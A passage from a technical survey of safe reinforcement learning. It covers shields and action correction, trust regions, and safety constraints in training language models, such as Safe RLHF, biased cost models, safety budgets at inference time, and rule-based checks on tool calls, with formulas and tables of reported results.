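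If a learning algorithm converges on ordinary Markov decision processes, it also converges with a fixed shield. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by combining the environment and the shield into a new Markov decision process. Each of its states contains the environment's state and the shield's memory, and its transitions include the shield's corrections. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the shielded problem, but that policy may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

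The argument requires the agent to observe any part of the shield's memory that affects the outcome. In the water tank, for example, the same proposal at the same water level can have different results depending on when the valve last moved, and an agent that observes only the level has no information about that timing. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, it must also keep using the same probabilities.

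The convergence argument for a fixed shield does not hold if the shield changes during training. For example, a shield might replace "down" with "left" for the first 1,000 episodes and then allow "down". Proposing "down" now leads to a different state, so the value the agent learned for that proposal is out of date. Learning can still converge if the shield eventually stops changing, but a replay buffer may contain misleading data from before the change. Storing the executed actions rather than the proposed ones avoids this problem, because the environment responds to "left" in the same way whatever the shield does.

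### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues tested the most extreme change, switching the shield off. They trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, for 5,000 episodes on each of six tasks. In one setting, they removed the shield all at once after 1,000 episodes. In another, they gradually lowered the probability of applying it from that point. Each episode can have at most one violation. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

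| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden removal, about 47% of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation, compared with 63% of all episodes for the agent trained without a shield. The agent had learned good routes but had no reason to avoid actions the shield had always blocked. With gradual removal, it occasionally experienced the consequences of such actions while the shield still prevented most accidents. The reward stayed close to that of the permanently shielded agent.

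An overly cautious shield is therefore a good training aid if it is removed gradually. A few violations remained, however, so gradual removal does not replace a permanent shield where a single accident is unacceptable.

### Why corrected actions remove the gradient

In the barrier-function example, the car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 30 m away, and the highest acceleration the shield allows is 0. If the agent proposes +1, +2 or +5 m/s², the shield executes 0, so all three proposals have the same result. An accurate critic gives them the same value, so its gradient with respect to the proposal is zero. Even if gentle braking would earn more reward, the agent gets no signal to move from +2 towards it.

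Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They study shields that execute the closest safe action. With several action variables, only part of the gradient disappears. Suppose the car's agent also controls the steering, which the shield leaves alone. For a proposal with too much acceleration, the derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposal are

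$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The agent can still learn to steer, but it gets no information about acceleration. If the shield also moved the steering to its limit, the whole matrix would be zero.

Random exploration helps only if some proposals are safe. If the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, only about one proposal in 740 is below 0, so a batch of 1,000 contains one or two proposals to brake from which the policy can learn.

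A shield's effect on training depends on where the developer places the correction. If the correction is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the actions the policy proposes. If it is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates the executed actions and the algorithm differentiates through the correction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. The updates are also identical for algorithms such as A2C, which use stochastic policies and a critic that evaluates only states.

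In TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action in each state, the update depends on where the correction is made. If it is made in the environment, the gradient disappears completely only when the critic is accurate, because an imperfect critic may still have a slope that happens to point in the right direction. If it is made in the policy, the derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction, whether or not the critic is accurate.

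### Four ways to restore the signal

One remedy is to credit the reward to the executed action. The algorithm records that an acceleration of 0 led to that reward, which is true whatever the agent proposed. This suits off-policy methods better than on-policy ones such as PPO and TRPO, because the shield's replacement action does not come from the current policy.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports that a critic trained on the policy's proposed actions can overvalue unsafe ones, because the observed outcomes come from the filter's corrected actions. Its method evaluates only executed actions and trains the policy to imitate them, with more weight on those that have a high advantage or that the filter corrected. In the ideal limit, the resulting policy satisfies the filter's constraints without the filter if the safe actions for each observation form a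 convex set. Convexity matters because a squared-error fit learns an average. If a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two actions may lead straight into it.

A second remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. A common choice is

$$w\,\|a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\|^2,$$

where $w$ is a weight. A proposal of +5 now costs more than one of +1, so the agent again has a reason to move towards safe actions. But the penalty also changes what the agent optimises. Suppose the best acceleration is exactly 0, at the boundary. A normally distributed policy centred there crosses the boundary half the time, with an average penalty of $w\sigma^2/2$ per step for a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The agent can reduce this penalty by braking more than necessary.

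Masking, the method a pre-shield uses, avoids the problem because the agent never chooses a blocked action. For a finite list of actions, the algorithm sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and scales up the others. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to continuous actions by shrinking the agent's action range to fit the safe range. If the agent can choose any value from −5 to 5 but only −1 to 1 is safe, a choice of 3 becomes 0.6. Different choices then always have different effects. However, their formula requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, and such a box may exclude many safe actions.

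The last remedy keeps the correction inside the policy and adds a second learning signal, because differentiating through the correction alone gives a zero gradient in the blocked direction. One option is to add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This penalty moves unsafe proposals towards the boundary of the safe set but never past it, and it ignores an action's long-term effects. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can also move the policy away from the boundary and into the safe set.

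### What the benchmarks found

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement with a random safe action, and projection to the closest safe action. They trained five algorithms, including TD3 and PPO, with ten seeds each on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. All three types of shield prevented every violation. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often.

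Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one works better than projecting it onto the closest safe one. Projection always puts the executed action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves very few safe actions at the next step. A random replacement can take the system further inside the set and also gives the agent more varied data. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution.

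Penalising the agent for corrections worked best with both replacement and projection, and the penalised agents earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action improved learning with projection but harmed it with replacement, especially for PPO. A random replacement is usually further from the agent's proposal than a projected action is, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it.

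A penalty does not help on every task. On the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only the agent with a three-action ranking and no penalty found the best route. Penalties help on Krasowski and colleagues' balancing tasks because staying safe and earning reward largely coincide there.

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies for projection on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy-management task. Without a remedy, TD3 did clearly better on the last three with the correction in the environment than with it in the policy, where several runs failed to converge. The added learning signals fixed this, and on every task at least one improved version matched or beat a penalty in the environment.

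The second critic worked better on three tasks. The simpler loss was better for navigation, where the best safe actions lie on the boundary. These results are for the best of four penalty weights, which a developer would have to find by trial and error. Differentiating through the correction also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Correcting actions in the environment, with a penalty where one is easy to tune, is therefore a sensible default.

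### Choosing a replacement by expected reward

A shield that always substitutes the same action can keep an agent safe but leave it stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the replacement action by its expected reward. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also trains on transitions simulated by a model of the environment.

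The shield checks whether the trained policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it doesn't, the shield copies the action values of nearby states and updates only the copy, using simulated transitions in which a basic shield corrects every unsafe action. After a last safety check, the agent takes the action with the highest updated value. Occasionally it takes a random safe action instead, which helps it escape loops.

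Jin and colleagues used the shield only after training, when the environment had changed. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the number of steps relative to the shortest possible route.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic shield that stops the agent | Never arrived | 1.00 |
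| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed environment | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | Never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacles without retraining. The basic shield did best at the gate only because waiting happened to be the right choice there. With new obstacles, increasing $N$ from 1 to 2 raised the computing time per step from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, even on these grids of at most 49 cells. The method approaches the best safe route only if the obstacles are static, the model is complete and the horizon is long enough.

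### Trust regions on proposed and executed actions

When an agent has both a shield and a trust region, the KL divergence can refer to the actions that the policy proposes or to those that the shield executes. The two can be very different. Suppose a post-shield replaces "down" with "left":

| Action | Old policy proposes | New policy proposes | Executed, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10% | 80% | 90% |
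| Right | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Down | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The KL divergence between the proposals is about 1.46, far above a typical limit of 0.01, but the executed behaviour is identical. A fixed post-shield cannot increase the KL divergence, because applying the same correction to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. A limit on the proposals therefore also holds for the executed behaviour, but it can make updates smaller than necessary.

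Masking can also increase the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Suppose the old network gives 98% to a blocked action and 1% each to left and right, and the new one gives 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.0026. After masking, the probabilities of left and right change from 50% each to 75% and 25%, and the KL divergence is 0.13, 50 times larger. The algorithm therefore has to measure the divergence after masking.

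The surrogate's probability ratios must also refer to the same kind of action throughout, either proposed or executed. In the table, the correct ratio for the executed action "left" is 1, because its probability stays at 90%. If the algorithm records the executed action but uses the network's probabilities for proposals, it calculates a ratio of 80% to 10% and gives the sample eight times the correct weight.

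Using proposals throughout gives the right result on average, but the weights are noisy. In this example, the weight is 8 for a proposal of "left" and 1/8 for "down", although the shield executes the same action in both cases. For continuous actions, proposals are usually the only practical choice, because projection sends many proposals to the same point on the boundary and the executed actions then have no ordinary probability density.

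If the shield is fixed and the updates consistently use the policy's proposed actions, the surrogate bound applies to the environment and shield together, so it limits the error in the predicted cost of the shielded policy, not of the policy alone. If the shield prevents every event that has a cost, the measured cost is zero and CPO makes ordinary TRPO updates. The policy may then become very dangerous without its shield, and the cost data would not show this.

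If the shield changes between updates, the bound no longer applies to the executed behaviour. Suppose the policy in the table stays the same but the new shield allows "down". The agent now executes "down" 80% of the time, although the old data contain no example of it. The KL divergence is zero between the old and new proposals but infinite between the old and new executed actions.

### Barrier functions with TRPO

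Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combine TRPO with a barrier-function filter. The filter starts from a rough model of the dynamics and uses a Gaussian process to learn what the model leaves out. At each step it adds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for discrete time steps,

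$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

with a constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and a margin for the model's uncertainty. If the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition, the filter relaxes it by the smallest possible amount. When this amount is never more than $\epsilon$, the system stays, with high probability, in the slightly larger set where $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$.

In the simplest version, TRPO proposes an action and the filter corrects it, but the corrections do not guide exploration. As Krasowski and colleagues describe, the full method also trains a neural network to predict the correction and adds the prediction to the agent's action before the filter checks it. The action is then often already safe, and exploration starts from safer behaviour.

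Cheng and colleagues tested the method with TRPO and DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, on balancing a pendulum and following other cars. The method stayed safe throughout training and learned from much less experience than the same algorithms without the filter. Some of this advantage comes from the dynamics model, which the unfiltered algorithms did not have.

When TRPO is combined with a shield, its KL limit covers only its own policy. It doesn't limit the shield's corrections, which change because the model changes at every policy update. For a normally distributed action with a standard deviation of 1, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by about 0.14. If the new model shifts the correction by 1, that alone can move the executed action about seven times as far. The barrier condition still protects the system, but the predicted reward may be wrong.

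### REVEL: updating the policy and the shield together

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a method that improves the shield during training without losing its guarantee. REVEL combines a neural network $f$ with a simpler backup policy $g$, made of linear rules for different regions of the state space. A verification program proves that $g$ never leaves a safe set $\phi$. The combined policy takes the network's action if every possible next state is in $\phi$, and otherwise takes $g$'s action.

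Each iteration has three steps:

1. Lift: a neural network learns to imitate the current backup policy.
2. Update: policy-gradient steps improve the network, while $g$ and $\phi$ stay fixed.
3. Project: the program searches for a new set of linear rules that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and is provably safe.

Like other backup-policy shields, REVEL does not rely on the neural network for safety, so every policy during training is safe even in the worst case. REVEL is a form of mirror descent, which alternates gradient steps with projections that minimise a measure of distance between policies. Trust-region methods use such a measure to limit the size of each update, but REVEL sets no fixed limit.

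Anderson and colleagues bound how much worse the backup policies are, on average over $T$ iterations, than the best policy of the same simple form. Apart from constants, the bound is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T+\epsilon}+\beta+L\zeta.$$

| Symbol | Source of error |
|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Random noise in the gradient estimates |
| $\epsilon$ | Inexact projection onto the safe linear rules |
| $\beta$ | Systematic sampling error in the gradient |
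| $L\zeta$ | Using the network's gradient in place of the combined policy's |

Here $\zeta$ is the largest probability that the backup policy has to act, and $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes from one policy to another. When the backup policy acts, the result does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing from that step. Corrected actions cause the same loss of information. More training reduces only the $1/T$ term. With $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the first term cannot fall below 0.1.

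The theorem assumes that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which is unrealistic for most control problems. It also doesn't cover how the backup policies compare with the best neural network. The bound is therefore more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting performance.

In experiments on ten control problems, REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where CPO did not, and it found better policies than a version whose shield never changed. The comparison with CPO favours REVEL, which started with a verified backup policy and a worst-case model of the environment. The comparison with the unchanging shield is fairer, and it supports updating the shield during training when a program can verify each new version.

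## Trust regions and shields in language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also limit each update and check outputs for safety. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. This is easier than robotics in one respect, because the next state is just the old text plus the new token, so nobody has to learn how the environment behaves. But safety is harder to measure. A sensor can register a collision, whereas deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which another model usually has to supply during training.

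### Ratio clipping and the KL penalty

Most of this training uses PPO or its relative Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Let $r$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(rA,\;\text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a token from a good response has become 20% more likely, a further increase no longer raises the objective, so the token's gradient becomes zero.

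TRPO limits the KL divergence between whole distributions, whereas clipping depends only on the sampled token. Qi and colleagues show that this token's probability ratio can misrepresent how much the distribution has changed. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks any further increase, although the probability has changed by less than one percentage point. Clipping does nothing when a common token falls from 99% to 80%, a change of 19 points, because the ratio is still 0.81. Their method, DPPO, limits the difference in probability instead of the ratio. It learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five large training setups. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that keeps each token's distribution within a KL limit, and *BandPO* (2026) makes the clipping range depend on the token's probability.

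Clipping compares the new policy with the previous one, so it does not limit total drift. Suppose half of a model's replies to a dangerous request begin with "Sorry". Ten updates that each multiply this probability by 0.8 would reduce it to about 5%. To discourage such drift, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning:

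$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. A high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, and the way the penalty is implemented can cancel its effect. A common estimate of the KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct penalty gradient on average, but adding it directly to the training loss gives an average penalty gradient of zero.

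Neither clipping nor the KL penalty measures harm. A model that stays close to an unsafe reference model keeps its unsafe behaviour, and even when the reference model is safe, a dangerous change can produce only a small KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in 100 is a request for something dangerous, and training raises the share of harmful answers to those prompts from 1% to 10%. That change alone may add only 0.0014 to the average KL divergence per response.

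The change in safety also depends on what the reward favours. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies verifiable rewards, such as a point for a correct maths answer, and bounds the change in safety by the covariance between reward and safety. If the two are independent, the best policy under a KL penalty is as safe as the reference model. This guarantee does not cover a reward that favours harmful answers, so a developer who wants to limit harm needs a separate cost function.

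### How small differences add up over 1,000 tokens

Even before an update, the policy that generates the data differs slightly from the one that the algorithm is training, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and they round numbers differently. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 per token between a standard sampler and the trainer.

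This is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. Suppose every token is such a choice, with the sampler using the fair coin and the trainer the biased one. KL divergences add up along a response:

| | One token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Upper bound on total variation (Pinsker) | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Actual total variation | 0.02 | 0.47 |
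| Best chance of guessing which program wrote it | 51% | 74% |

Every ratio in this example is 1.04 or 0.96, so clipping has no effect. It would allow all 1,000 ratios to reach 1.2, which would make the whole response about $10^{79}$ times as likely as before. Per-token clipping therefore does not enforce a trust region over long outputs.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that clipping works in only one direction. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 90%, the ratio is 900. PPO does not clip that ratio when the response has a negative advantage, so a numerical disagreement can produce a huge gradient. Ignoring the token prevents the bad gradient but does not bring the two policies closer together.

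Trust Region Masking drops a whole response from the update if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, set at 0.05 in one experiment. This kept training stable on maths problems, where clipping had made the instability worse. But the method discards long responses more often. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, it drops about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. The error bound also requires the limit to hold for every possible text, and a batch of accepted responses cannot prove that it does.

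A few extreme updates may cause most of the instability in training. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually get all of them right. Without a trust region, training collapsed even at very small learning rates. They prevented the collapse by blocking only updates on badly scored responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 50 percentage points. These were at most 0.5% of all updates.

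### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether rounding differences alone can ruin training. It compares a standard sampler with one that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard run began to get worse after step 280, and its score on a maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached 0.534. In a separate GRPO experiment, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat. Those estimates compared the trainer with its own earlier version, so they did not include the sampler's error.

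That model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through, and its probability can then change sharply. Mismatch also comes from samplers that store numbers at low precision to save memory, or that keep generating with old weights after the trainer has updated them.

The usual correction weights each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the sampler produces the text before it. CPO's surrogate has the same limitation. Exact weights can also be extremely noisy for mixture-of-experts models, so most methods cap them, which introduces some bias.

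Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best correction for the mismatch depends on its cause. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using either a low-precision sampler or one that kept its initial weights throughout. With a matched sampler, test accuracy was 46.5%. One correction, score centring, subtracts the average gradient that the mismatch would cause even if every token had the same advantage.

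| Correction | Accuracy, low-precision sampler | Accuracy, old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Capped probability ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Ratios and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

PPO did badly with old weights partly because it measured each change from the trainer's latest policy instead of the one that generated the data. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with DPPO, where training collapsed after they switched a stable version to a recomputed reference policy. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities also takes about 25% less compute, because the trainer does not have to recompute them.

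In tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, one reinforcement learning method broke down at about 12 times the standard numerical mismatch and another at about 60 times. At 12 times, the KL divergence is roughly 0.01 per token, which is TRPO's usual limit for an entire update. In long texts, numerical error can therefore reach the trust region's limit before the policy has learned anything.

### Safe RLHF

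Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a separate cost model. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

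Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method with PPO. This requirement is considerably weaker, because nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +9. A developer therefore has to set a stricter limit to leave a margin.

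Three rounds of Safe RLHF training reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% for the initial model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful than the initial one. Dai and colleagues also tested seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF.

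Later methods change what the constraint covers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, so the constraint accounts for rare high costs that an average can obscure. It reports responses that are less harmful than the baselines' and competitive in helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) returns a model only if it passes a final test on held-out data, which requires an upper confidence bound on the average cost to be within the limit. The bound applies to the learned cost, so the test cannot detect harms that the cost model misses.

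Safe RLHF also takes a lot of memory and computation, because it involves training a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model itself (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025).

### When the cost model is wrong

In Safe RLHF's second and third rounds, the cost model classified about 85% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. If a classifier had that accuracy on both safe and harmful responses, and 2.45% of responses were harmful, it would flag about 17% of all responses, most of them harmless. A 5% limit on flagged responses would then be impossible to meet, even though the true rate of harmful responses is about half that limit.

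*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) works out how a biased scorer affects a Lagrangian method. If the scorer overstates the rate of harm by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, training settles at a true rate of $\varepsilon-b$. With a limit of 10%, the true rate settles at 6% if the scorer reads 4 points too high and at 14% if it reads 4 points too low. A larger overstatement can make the limit unattainable, so that the multiplier rises to its maximum, while a larger understatement can switch the constraint off because the policy always appears safe. Even a scorer that ranks responses perfectly can be biased in this way.

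Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful assistance and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal limit would have required an impossible true rate of −6%. The multiplier therefore kept pushing the model to refuse less, although it was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests, and this worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores with about 200 labelled responses for each kind of score.

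GRPO creates another difficulty because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Suppose two responses have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$ for a score of $p$ and a multiplier of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with $\lambda=4$ they are 0 and −2. After standardisation, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) solves this by standardising reward and cost separately before weighting them. Han used this method for the constrained runs below, which are averages over three seeds:

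| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction had a larger effect than the constraint. General ability did not change, and refusals stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400 legitimate requests. The limits apply to the training prompts, which Han selected for difficulty, so they do not guarantee the same rates on other prompts. On an unseen set of attacks hidden in images, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the 10% limit.

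### Safety budgets during generation

Constraints can also apply while a trained model generates text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost at this stage without changing the model's weights, but it still controls cost only on average. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit on every response. Their method, InferenceGuard, applies Sootla and colleagues' cost budget and penalty for exceeding it to text, token by token. A small critic uses the language model's internal state to predict how a partial answer will turn out. The program generates several continuations, scores them and keeps the best.

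Ji and colleagues prove that a policy with a finite expected cost in the penalised problem stays within the budget with probability 1. This "almost surely safe" guarantee depends on the cost function that the developer supplies, so a harmful sentence with a cost of zero does not count as a violation. The practical version also relies on a learned critic and considers only a few continuations. It produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, the final Safe RLHF model. Starting from a model that is already safe makes a large difference because the search can only choose among the continuations that the model generates.

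This method does not require retraining the language model, but every answer takes more computation. A search that generates eight continuations and keeps one produces about eight times as many tokens. Unlike a robot, a language model nearly always has a safe fallback, since it can refuse or stop, but using that fallback too often makes the model unhelpful.

### Rules for tool calls

A language model that can run code, send money or change bookings can also have a shield made up of rules about its actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation before a bank transfer to anyone who is not a family member. Other possible responses are to stop the action, replace it or have the model reconsider.

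These checks prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and, in tests with simulated household robots, all hazardous actions. They took only milliseconds to run, but writing the rules is harder. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous actions.

A shield's guarantee covers only what its rules describe. A rule that requires confirmation for transfers above \$1,000 allows ten transfers of \$200 unless it also tracks the total. *Soteria* (2026) therefore applies rules to the whole sequence of tool calls. One rule requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it, and each tool has conditions on its inputs. Such a check can prove that the lookup came first, but not that the user wanted to cancel.
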